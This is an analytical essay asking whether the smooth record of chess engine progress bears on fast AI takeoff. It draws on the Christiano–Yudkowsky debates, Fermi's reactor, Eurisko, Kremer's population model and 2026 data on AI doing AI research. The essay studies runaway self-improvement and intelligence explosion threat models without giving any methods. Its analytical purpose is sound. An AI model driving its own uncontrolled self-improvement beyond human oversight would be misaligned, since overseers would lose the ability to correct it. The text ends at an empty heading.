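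Chan and colleagues point out a problem with the last of these, which is that better algorithms also make the largest training runs more powerful. If an experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of those runs to be informative, better algorithms don't reduce the compute researchers need for it. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible in that case and leave it open otherwise. Nobody has established whether experiments have to grow with the largest runs.

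Chess data can't settle this dispute. Fishtest's count of tests combines programmers' ideas with computer time, so it doesn't show how well one could replace the other. In AI research, a more efficient training method can reduce the computing needed for the next experiment. Better chess play never reduced the computing needed for tests, so the Stockfish estimate doesn't show how much such a reduction would help.

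## Does smooth chess progress count against fast takeoff in any other way?

AI could also pull far ahead of people without a feedback loop. Researchers might discover one decisive algorithm, a small gain might carry AI past an important threshold, or someone might suddenly spend far more on it than anyone had before. None of these requires AI systems to do AI research, so the objection that chess engines never designed their successors doesn't apply, and smooth chess progress could be evidence against them.

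### One decisive algorithm

The best-known evidence for this route comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level in 2017 after three days of self-play. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky pointed out that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. Within two years, Go programs went from posing no threat to professionals to being far stronger than all of them. Yudkowsky had based most of his case against Hanson on self-improvement, but he thought Go showed that progress could look like a runaway without it. He had not expected this progress himself and had lost money betting against AlphaGo.

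Like the argument from Go, the argument from smooth chess progress judges how much a good idea can add at once by looking at a board game in which people did the research. Anyone who counts Go as evidence for large jumps should therefore count chess as evidence against them.

AI Impacts finds the one-algorithm argument weak, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. Rob Bensinger of MIRI questioned this kind of reply in a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that whether an undiscovered algorithm could do science as well as a person on modest hardware is a fact about the world, and that the small effects of most past innovations don't settle it. He is right about any particular algorithm, but past cases, including chess, can still be evidence of how often a field contains one that would cause a large jump.

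### The chess and Go graphs

Earlier in that discussion, in September 2021, Yudkowsky, Cotra and Paul Christiano argued about how large these jumps had been. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected gradual progress, thought Yudkowsky was overestimating AlphaGo. He asked what Yudkowsky expected a graph of chess engine quality to look like, and whether neural networks would produce a noticeable jump. Yudkowsky guessed that the slope would rise a bit for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for AlphaZero and its relatives, but said he had no strong opinion. The next day Christiano posted the Swedish ratings. He didn't know how much neural networks had added either, because he thought only the last data point included them. He wanted to see another data point after programmers had refined the networks.

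The series that AI Impacts analysed is a poor test of Yudkowsky's guess. Deep Blue was never on the Swedish list, and the series ends before Stockfish adopted a neural network. The largest step came in 2008, and neither of them mentioned it. Stockfish's unusually large gain in 2020 does fit Yudkowsky's guess about neural networks, though it came from a network that its programmers added to an existing engine.

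For Go, Christiano started from the old trend of about one stone a year. By his first estimate, the original AlphaGo was close to that trend, and AlphaZero was about five or six years ahead of it. (The paper he linked describes AlphaGo Zero.) Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones with hindsight to make the jump look smaller, and asked for Elo ratings. Christiano explained that he was already using "stone" for a fixed Elo difference, and that the Go graph dated from before AlphaGo. He then redid the calculation:

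- DeepMind's figures put the program about 3,200 Elo points above the best system of 2012.
- At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress.
- About five years had passed, which left it 11 years ahead.
- At least two of those years came from using more hardware during play, and ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate differences at the top.

This suggested a lead of seven to nine years, but Christiano's best guess was ten, all things considered. He agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5".

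In chess, the same general method achieved much less. AlphaZero's lead over the 2016 version of Stockfish equaled one or two years of progress at the Swedish list's average rate, and that version was already about a year old. So AlphaZero was perhaps a year ahead of schedule in chess and ten years ahead in Go.

Christiano attributed the large jumps in Go to how little people had invested in Go programs before DeepMind. When many people work on a problem, they have usually already found most of the improvements that a newcomer would otherwise find all at once. Chess had attracted far more work and progressed more smoothly, which supports this explanation. But two games can't establish it, and they differ in other ways. Handwritten evaluations had worked much better in chess than in Go, and chess engines were close enough to perfect play that even a much better program would draw most of its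 games.

If Christiano's explanation is right, AI research today should resemble chess more than Go, because many well-funded companies compete in it. This is probably the most useful point a sceptic about fast takeoff can take from the chess record. It would be less reassuring if the decisive ability came from an area those companies had neglected.

### A sudden rise in investment

Go also illustrates the investment route, since a large company entered a field of hobbyists and small research groups. AI Impacts has a theoretical reason to expect few such surprises where the payoff is large. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would anticipate this and spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts doesn't know how well history supports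 this theory.

Deep Blue is the closest case in chess. It beat Kasparov about nine years before the best program on the Swedish list overtook the highest human rating, so IBM's money and special chips had clearly given it a lead of several years over ordinary computers. But the lead built up gradually. According to the speeds given earlier, the machines became 40 times faster in the four years before IBM hired their builders and 100 times faster in the eight years after, so their doubling time lengthened from about 9 months to about 14.

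So a rich sponsor can get years ahead of everyone else without a sudden jump in its own progress. But this is only one project, and it is weak evidence about what happens when spending multiplies within a year or two. The Swedish series is even weaker evidence because its testers used standard hardware. It leaves out the most expensive chess machine ever built, so it would look smooth whatever that machine achieved.

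### Thresholds

Even steady technical progress can have sudden effects. A boat that gets a little better every year will one day be able to reach the next island. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The step from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while the step from 66 to 200 transforms society, though the rate of progress is the same.

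Chess gives one measurement of how abruptly machines overtake a person. To go from an expected score of 10% against a given opponent to 90%, an engine must gain

2 × 400 × log₁₀ 9 ≈ 763 points

At the Swedish average of 55 points a year, that takes about 14 years. Newspapers could report a single date on which a computer beat the world champion, but computers took much longer to go from usually losing to usually winning.

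Yudkowsky's threshold is different and concerns how many kinds of task a system can do. In his example, human brains evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other humans, but they can also build nuclear plants. Chimpanzees share most of that brain design and can't do a tenth of the job. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they would pick up such a gain early.

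Chess engines show what happens when people deliberately optimise a skill, and in that respect they support Christiano. But an engine rated 3,500 plays the same game as one rated 1,600, so chess is very weak evidence about whether there is a threshold at which a small improvement in a general system would open up many new tasks.

### From gradual skills to gradual self-improvement

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and that systems that speed up AI research slightly will come before systems that speed it up a lot. He expected AI's ability to make further progress without human help to rise gradually, like any other ability. Researchers could in principle measure this ability.

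In a 2021 discussion of this with colleagues, Christiano proposed graphing how long each AI system would take to reach runaway progress by itself. He guessed that this time might halve every year. Going from two years, or about 17,500 hours, to two hours takes a little over 13 halvings. So if people did all the work, a system that needed two hours would arrive about 13 years after one that needed two years. But somebody could start the slower system first, and it would finish long before the faster one arrived.

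Chess supports only one step in this argument, that skills improve gradually when people work on them. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, had already used chess that way. Chess programs took decades to go from beginner to champion, and Go, poker and backgammon programs seemed to be improving gradually too. If general AI combined many such skills, each crossing the human range at a different time, it should also take a while to get from minimum-wage work to AI research.

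Grace also gave reasons for doubt. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, but a very rough calculation suggested that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. Brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about one third, and a doubling is about seven standard deviations of brain size, so it should raise intelligence by about two standard deviations. Grace converted that into Elo points using another writer's unsupported estimate. If AI scaled more like brains than like chess programs, it could cross the range of human ability much faster.

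Another problem, raised by a reader of Grace's post, is that the gap between a beginner and a grandmaster comes partly from years of practice at chess. The decades that programs took to cross that gap may therefore be a poor measure of the distance between an average mind and an exceptional one.

### What Christiano expected after the takeover

Christiano did not think gradual progress ruled out sharp acceleration later. He considered a simple model in which human and AI researchers can fully replace each other. AI takes over when its contribution to progress exceeds the earlier human rate. Four successive doublings of AI output would take a year each, and the doublings after the takeover would take six months, three months and so on.

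From the takeover onwards, those times add up to a year:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

In the simple model, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's Moore's law example. Christiano thought this model was unlikely, because people and AI working together would probably be faster than AI alone, and that would spread the acceleration over a longer period. But he said progress could be faster if self-improvement were as neglected as Go had been. Investment might then rise from a few individuals to $10 billion from Google within a few years, which would shorten the last human-driven doublings too. He also agreed that if AI improving AI were like AlphaZero, it "would happen extremely fast".

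Even what he called slow takeoff would be far faster than current growth, which doubles world output about every 25 years. He defined slow takeoff as a full four-year period in which world output doubles, before the first one-year period in which it doubles. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave fast takeoff, by that definition, about a one-in-three chance.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed *Takeoff speeds* a week before the exchange about chess. Yudkowsky accepted that mediocre self-improvers would come before great ones but denied that they would come years before. He said that an almost-critical nuclear reactor existed about an hour before the first critical one. In a reactor, a multiplication factor of 0.999 shrinks the number of neutrons to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 increases it about 22,000-fold.

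Astral Codex Ten doubted the comparison because AI research has no equivalent of neutron loss. A reactor has to replace its neutrons in every generation, whereas a better algorithm remains available after its discoverers move on. The Jones equation supports this doubt. If β is 1, ten doublings of efficiency lower the growth rate by about 7% in a system with r at 0.99 and raise it by about 7% in a system with r at 1.01. Even after that thousandfold gain, an observer could hardly tell the two systems apart. Crossing r = 1 matters in the long run, but it doesn't by itself produce a sudden change.

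A sharper threshold could come when AI takes over the last tasks that only people can do. Suppose people still do a share h of the work and AI does the rest in almost no time. Research then runs 1/h times as fast as before, or 10 times as fast when h is 10% and 100 times as fast when h is 1%. The speed rises continuously, but most of the increase comes near the end. Christiano's view fits a world in which h falls over many years, while Yudkowsky's fits one in which AI is of little use until the final pieces are in place and h then drops within weeks. Christiano's view seems more plausible here because programmers were already using AI tools for part of their work in 2021, but AI could still take over the last 10% quickly.

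Chess provides no evidence here, because people and their computers did practically all the research on chess engines throughout the record. The record therefore contains no case in which better play by the engines made h fall.

### Most feedback loops stay small

AI Impacts argues from a base rate. The world has many positive feedback loops, but few ever come to dominate it, so the fact that AI could improve AI is not enough to expect an intelligence explosion. We would need a stronger reason to think this loop would be exceptional.

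This argument barely relies on chess. The page uses the chess ratings to illustrate what a discontinuity looks like, and its discussion of feedback loops doesn't refer to them. The smooth curve couldn't add much either, because a base rate for feedback loops needs cases with feedback loops, and computer chess had only weak ones. Those weak loops could count as more cases of loops that stayed small, but they provide little evidence about a loop in which the product does the research.

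The base rate is still a good reason for caution, as is Hanson's point that growth has made only three large and lasting jumps. But the base rate lumps together very different loops, most of which strengthen one input to a process while the others stay scarce. AI Impacts would take the argument for an explosion more seriously if quantitative models of the relevant relationships pointed to very fast growth. The estimates of r from AI research are an attempt to quantify those relationships. They are too uncertain to settle the question, but they are more direct evidence than a count of unrelated loops.

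### A bet on the size of jumps

Christiano wanted bets on almost anything that could be measured before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky found few to offer, because he thought he knew little about that period and usually expected existing trends to continue. He did predict that AI would cross the human range faster and faster in one skill after another, as it had in Go compared with chess. But Christiano also expected future crossings to take years rather than decades, so this prediction didn't distinguish their views much either.

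Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano said in advance that losing might raise his probability of fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. By Bayes' rule, that change would imply that AI was about 2.3 times as likely to reach gold-medal standard by 2025 if takeoff will be fast than if it won't.

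Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. But the result is weaker evidence of jumps than the odds suggest. Christiano had warned that it would reveal little about progress in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than any AI had solved.

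Chess is relevant to this part of the dispute because it is a well-measured case of how much a new method adds in a field where many people have already worked. The lack of any jump longer than ten years and AlphaZero's small lead over Stockfish both modestly favour Christiano, though his ten-year estimate for Go shows how far a less crowded field can depart from that pattern. How fast progress would be after AI takes over the research is a separate question. In both Christiano's simple model and Yudkowsky's Moore's law example, doublings come at a steady rate while people do the research and take less and less time afterwards, so the chess graph would look the same under either one.

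## What would a field need to provide a real test?

A useful test of a feedback loop needs a record that would look different depending on whether the loop died out or led to runaway growth. Several fields seem to offer such a record, including the design of computers with the help of computers and programs that work on themselves, but each lacks something a test needs.

### The conditions

First, the field's product has to do part of the field's research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes the general case as a system whose outputs can become inputs. If a better product leaves research effort unchanged, the field's record contains no example of such a feedback loop. A loop is only the minimum requirement, because growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

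An observer has to watch several rounds of self-improvement, because the first round alone doesn't show whether the total speed-up will level off or keep growing. Suppose the first round makes progress 10% faster. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total speed-up approaches 20%. If each later round adds a fifth more than the one before, the first three rounds add 10, 12 and 14.4 percentage points, and the total grows without limit.

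Human effort, computing power and the machines' own contribution need separate records, because they tend to rise together. Erdil and colleagues show how much this matters with data on the US economy, where research effort and productivity had a correlation of 0.974 between 1948 and 2014. When two quantities have a correlation of ρ, the number of observations that help to separate their effects shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ²:

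67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3

Sixty-seven years of data therefore do the work of about three.

Even separate records don't show what causes what, because good progress can attract more computers. A real test needs an outside event that changes the machines' contribution, such as a supply failure that takes computers away from some research teams but not others. The Stockfish study had no such event to use.

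Performance also has to be far from its ceiling. Davidson and colleagues point out that accelerating growth is always part of an S-curve, because returns fall as a system approaches a physical limit. A strong feedback loop would look weak if measurement began near that limit.

Finally, people who disagree about the loop should say in advance what they expect. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve for the return on reinvested intelligence and name the historical observations that would prove it wrong. Otherwise, a sceptic can attribute faster progress to people working harder, and a believer can attribute a lack of change to the machines doing too little of the work. Both explanations are sometimes correct, so the sides need to agree beforehand on how to measure effort, and each needs to state how large a speed-up it predicts.

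### How large a contribution would show up?

Machines also have to do enough of the research for their effect on growth to be detectable. In the Jones equation, the growth rate is proportional to E^λ, where E is research effort. If machines add 5% to effort, the growth rate is multiplied by 1.05^λ. Chess engines that had been gaining 50 Elo points a year would then gain at most 52.5 if λ is at most 1, and about 51 with the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish.

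Yearly gains in chess vary far more than that. In the Swedish series, the 303-point jump of 2008 and the five-year plateau that followed are enough by themselves to give the yearly gains a standard deviation of at least 47 points. Take 50 as a round figure, and suppose an analyst compares the average gain over n years before the machines started helping with the average over n years afterwards. For a true difference of D points a year to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for detection, the analyst needs

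n = 8 × 50² / D² = 20,000 / D²

| Machines add to effort | Yearly gain if λ = 1 | Years needed on each side | Yearly gain if λ = 0.39 | Years needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5 | 3,200 | 51.0 | about 21,000 |
| 20% | 60 | 200 | 53.7 | about 1,500 |
| 100% | 100 | 8 | 65.6 | about 80 |

The figures are rough because the calculation treats the years as independent and ignores that ideas get harder to find. Even so, a small loop would clearly be invisible in any graph of ratings that people could collect. Playing more test games wouldn't help much, because it would measure each engine's strength more precisely, but most of the variation comes from the irregular arrival of good ideas and new hardware.

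Changes in human effort would also hide a small contribution from machines. The number of tests Stockfish's developers ran grew by about 23% a year, so an extra 5% from machines would look like twelve weeks of ordinary growth.

### Fermi's pile

It is possible to learn about a feedback loop before it can sustain itself, and the first nuclear reactor is a good example of how. The physicist Enrico Fermi's team built it in late 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium into what they called a pile. Let k be the average number of new neutrons per neutron. One neutron from outside the chain reaction then leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

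1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

This gives 2 neutrons when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The reaction still dies out in each case, but the total shows how close it is to sustaining itself. The reciprocal of the total is 1 − k, which falls to zero when k reaches 1. Anyone who can measure the total at several stages can plot its reciprocal to see whether it is approaching zero.

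*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team did this. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and these served as the outside supply. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. A bigger pile gives a higher reading even if the quality of its materials stays the same, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the reading. That ratio should reach zero at the critical size.

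| Layers built | Reading (counts per minute) | Radius² / reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

Fermi's curve reached zero at about layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57, where k was about 1.0006 with all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips removed.

The early readings gave a less exact forecast. A straight line through the values for layers 29 and 36 reaches zero at layer 49, seven layers too soon. A line through the values for layers 45 and 51 reaches zero at layer 54, two layers too soon. So measurements taken while the loop was weak showed that a threshold was coming and roughly where, and the forecast improved as the loop got stronger. Both forecasts placed the threshold too early, which is the safer error, but forecasts in another field could place it too late.

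The pile also met the other conditions. Fermi's team had tested the materials separately in smaller experiments, which underestimated how well neutrons would multiply in them by only about 0.003 or 0.004. The team could also change k from outside. Any one of the cadmium strips could stop the reaction from sustaining itself, so the team could switch the loop off and on while everything else stayed the same.

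The prediction also came before the result. Yudkowsky recounts that on 2 December the team pulled out the last rod in steps, and after each step the neutron level rose and then settled. Before the decisive step, Fermi announced that this time the level would keep climbing. Someone extrapolating only from the earlier steps would have expected it to settle again.

The readings below the threshold did not show how fast the reaction would grow above it. Fermi's report gives a doubling time of about a minute. (Yudkowsky gives two minutes, which is close to Fermi's "relaxation time", probably the time the neutron level takes to grow 2.7-fold.) Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons are delayed. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi had to know about the delay from other work. A test of self-improving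 AI would likewise have to measure how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes.

Yudkowsky warns against treating the pile as an analogy for AI. One difference is that uranium atoms behave the same way every time, while researchers use up the easy ideas, so k in research could fall even as the machines improve. But measuring the loop while it is weak and someone outside it controls its strength could work for research too.

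### Chess as a pile with almost no uranium

In chess, k would be the number of extra rating points that each point of improvement adds to the next round by making engine research more productive. For most of the record, k was close to zero. If outside causes alone would raise ratings by 100 points, the total gain would be 101 points at a k of 0.01 and 103 at a k of 0.03. That difference is too small to detect in any rating list, although the second loop is three times as strong.

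Chess also had no equivalent to adding layers to the pile. An engine rated 3,500 can do no more programming than one rated 1,600, so k did not rise with playing strength, and there was never a series of increasing readings to extrapolate. Decades of chess ratings are like decades of readings from a pile with three or four lumps of uranium in it. Those readings would be accurate and steady, but nobody could use them to predict what would happen at layer 56.

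Using engines to produce training data has probably raised k a little since 2020. But by then the best engines were drawing most of their games against each other, so performance was already close to its ceiling. Nobody has separately measured how much the better data added.

AlphaZero's training run comes closer to a proper experiment because it included many rounds and its designers controlled the conditions. However, its feedback loop covered only the training data, not the research on the training method.

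### Computer-aided chip design

Chip design looks like a much better candidate, because engineers use computers to design the chips for the next computers. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its designers drew the layout largely by hand. Today's largest chips have more than a hundred billion, which no team could place without software. Faster chips run that software faster, so the field has a real feedback loop.

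Available records of transistor counts, computing power per dollar and the chip industry's research spending show decades of steady exponential progress and steeply rising research effort, with no runaway acceleration. Davidson and colleagues suggest that r, the returns to research effort, has recently been about 5 in chip technology, counting all research inputs. They put r at about 3 for human thinking alone, assuming it makes up 60% of those inputs. Both figures are well above 1, so progress should have accelerated sharply if chips had been doing all the research.

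This should not count as a failed prediction of a runaway, because design software can be indispensable without doing much of the research. If engineers spend a fifth of a project waiting for simulations and automatic layout, even infinitely fast computers would shorten the project by only a fifth. People would still have to decide what to build, and factories would still take years to construct.

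The main condition that chip design fails to meet is separate measurement of the machines' contribution. Research budgets combine engineers' pay with spending on software, computers and equipment, and Erdil and colleagues warn that a count of researchers misses improvements in their tools. They also cite critics who found that conclusions about Moore's law depend on how research input is measured. A steady curve could therefore mean that design software did little, or that it did a great deal and made up for ideas getting harder to find. Competing chip designers also bought much the same software, so there is no group without it to compare them with.

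### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can translate themselves. This is probably the most literal case of a program working on itself, and it is easy to measure.

Suppose programmers find a way to make compiled programs run 20% faster and add it to a compiler's source code. They first translate the new source with the old compiler. The result produces faster programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler made it. When they use it to translate the same source again, they get a compiler that also runs faster. A third translation produces the same compiler again. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this to check for errors. They build the compiler three times and compare the second and third versions, which should match.

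When a compiler compiles itself, the gains stop after one useful round because running faster does not help it invent a new optimisation. It applies the same list of techniques however often it translates itself. A real test first requires a product that does some of the creative part of the research. A compiler does none of it, so a sceptic cannot use this example to show that self-improvement stalls.

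A faster compiler saves its programmers some waiting. If they spend 5% of their time waiting for it, making it 20% faster frees less than 1% of their total working time. By the calculation above, the effect on progress would be far too small to detect. Compilers also show that a program can process itself any number of times without anything accumulating.

### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to make the creative part loop as well. His 1976 program AM explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, that pointed it towards promising topics and experiments. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, trace AM's limits to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat designed his next program, Eurisko, to fix this by treating heuristics as one more field to explore. Better heuristics could then help it find even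 better ones, which makes Eurisko an early attempt at recursive self-improvement.

*The Nature of Heuristics*, an early report on the project, explains why this seemed feasible. A discovery program needs a field in which it can collect its own data. It could propose experiments in molecular biology, but no machine of the time could carry them out. Mathematics, programming and games don't have this problem. Neither does the study of heuristics, because a program can record and inspect its own behaviour.

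The best-known measure of Eurisko's ability comes from Traveller, a science-fiction war game. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes a tournament over the July 4 weekend of 1981 in which players designed fleets on a budget of one trillion credits, with some fifty factors involved in each ship. Lenat entered a fleet designed with Eurisko and won, then won again the next year under changed rules. He had sifted the program's ideas between runs, and he credited himself with about 60% of the first win and Eurisko with 40%.

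Winning showed that Eurisko could help find unusual designs, but not whether each new heuristic made the next one easier to find, which is what matters for a feedback loop. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* that learning heuristics had been "much more difficult than was realized initially" and that the first successes had only just come. No runaway improvement followed, and Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that the promise of AM "was not borne out" and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

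This is mild evidence that a loop made of 1980s heuristics was well below the self-sustaining level. The evidence can't be stronger, because nobody separated the program's contribution from Lenat's over successive rounds. The 60–40 split is one person's estimate for one tournament. The computer scientist Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Eurisko lacks such studies too. It may have stalled because useful heuristics ran out, because its computers were too slow or because Lenat moved on to other work. Each explanation would imply something different about a more capable system.

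### Population and technology

The longest candidate record covers the whole human population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, models a loop in which more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and those people have still more ideas. If each person is equally likely to invent something, technology improves at a rate proportional to the population P. If technology also limits how many people can live, population growth follows the same rule:

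(1/P) dP/dt = cP

A larger population should therefore grow by a larger percentage each year, so doubling times should shrink. A population of P should take 1/(2cP) years to double. Kremer's main regression on world population estimates puts c at about 0.0052 per year per billion people. The table compares the doubling times this implies with rough historical ones from Davidson and colleagues.

| Starting population | Starting year | Years to double in Kremer's model | Years it took |
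|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 0 | 480 | 1,100 |
| 400 million | 1100 | 240 | 660 |
| 800 million | 1760 | 120 | 140 |
| 1.6 billion | 1900 | 60 | 60 |
| 3.2 billion | 1960 | 30 | 40 |

The equation fits well from 1760 to 1960 and much worse before that. After the 1960s, growth slowed as people became richer and had fewer children, which Kremer's fuller model allows for. If the model is right, this loop accelerated for a very long time and then stopped accelerating well before population would have become infinite.

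Kremer also found something close to an outside intervention. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several regions, which had almost no contact again until about 1500. The larger regions began with more people, so the model predicts that they would develop faster. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. Four regions can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so the chance of this match is 1 in 24 if land area makes no difference. A fifth region, tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania, lost its whole population, and including it lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

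This comparison is better than any of the other candidates', but it covers only five regions. Larger regions also differ in ways other than population, such as having more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also gets the order right more easily than the amounts. When Kremer fitted it to the Old World's population density, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimated 0.36.

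The long series has a worse problem with its data. The 2020 post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. It argues that a one-off jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a loop that had been accelerating for thousands of years. Christiano replied in the comments that bad data should make people less certain without favouring the jump, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the records are better. Both points seem right. There is still good evidence for the recent acceleration, but its cause is much harder to identify because trade, science and fossil fuels all expanded in the same centuries.

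Kremer's population series doesn't measure research effort and results separately either, because population stands for both in his equation. The series has no independent record of technology, so it can't show how much of the growth came from new ideas. Kremer's loop also added researchers who were about as able as their parents, whereas in recursive self-improvement the researchers themselves get better. Even perfect data would therefore mainly show how much is gained by having more people work on a problem, and wouldn't settle how much is gained by making them more able.

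## Does AI research now provide that test?

AI research meets the condition that computer chess never met, because AI systems now do part of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025. Chan and colleagues cite another Anthropic measure, by which the share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

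Even if AI does a large share of AI research, the feedback loop may be weak. Its strength depends on how much sooner each improvement makes the next one arrive. Chip designers can't work without their design software, but nobody knows how much of their progress it explains.

### How much faster people work

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran the best-known trial of AI tools. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

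That result is now out of date, and METR had trouble updating it. The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had taken part before finished 18% faster with AI, and new recruits finished 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. A trial like this loses its control group if developers refuse to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden it.

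METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way around this. METR randomly assigned each participant an AI model and gave them all eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). Participants using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single, clearly scored task, but it compares one generation of AI with a later one, which is closer to what a feedback loop depends on than a comparison between AI and no AI.

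Inside Anthropic, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa worked out what it could mean for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and more code can partly make up for less of other kinds of work, a standard economic formula gives

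speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

If code could not replace other work, even instant coding would only have doubled the amount of code, because the non-coding half of each project would take as long as before. An eightfold rise therefore suggests a substantial gain, unless much of the extra code has little value. A reader of the note suggested that engineers may be testing more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

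Outside the AI companies, only part of the gain in coding productivity from AI tools has reached firms' software output. Chen and Stratton (2026) found this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* by comparing 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Anthropic has also found code review to be a bottleneck in its own work.

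The largest figures come from people's own estimates. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research employees estimated how much they could produce with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, compared with working without AI. The median estimate was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR has found that developers' estimates of their own speed-ups can be quite unreliable, so the survey is better evidence that AI helps than of how much it helps.

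### What AI systems have found themselves

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an early example of a closed loop. A language model proposes changes to a program, and automatic tests decide which ones to keep. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and it sped up an operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. At that pace, a 1% gain is worth about two days of ordinary progress, too little to see on a graph of AI progress.

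Later systems have done much better on tasks of this type. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't apply to a real training run, but the comparison between models is fair.

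Anthropic also gave agents the open research problem of how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A strong model scored 0% if it did no better than its weak supervisor and 100% if it did as well as one trained on the correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

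Choosing what to work on is harder to test than these tasks, which all came with a score. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. A second model, which was shown how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models can therefore catch many mistakes, but a lab that always followed their advice would also give up many good decisions.

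Results on other people's work are similar. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can complete in hours or days. According to its *Our latest work* page, Epoch AI tried six models in November on tasks from its own work. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capability index, met its standard for employees.

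### Has progress sped up?

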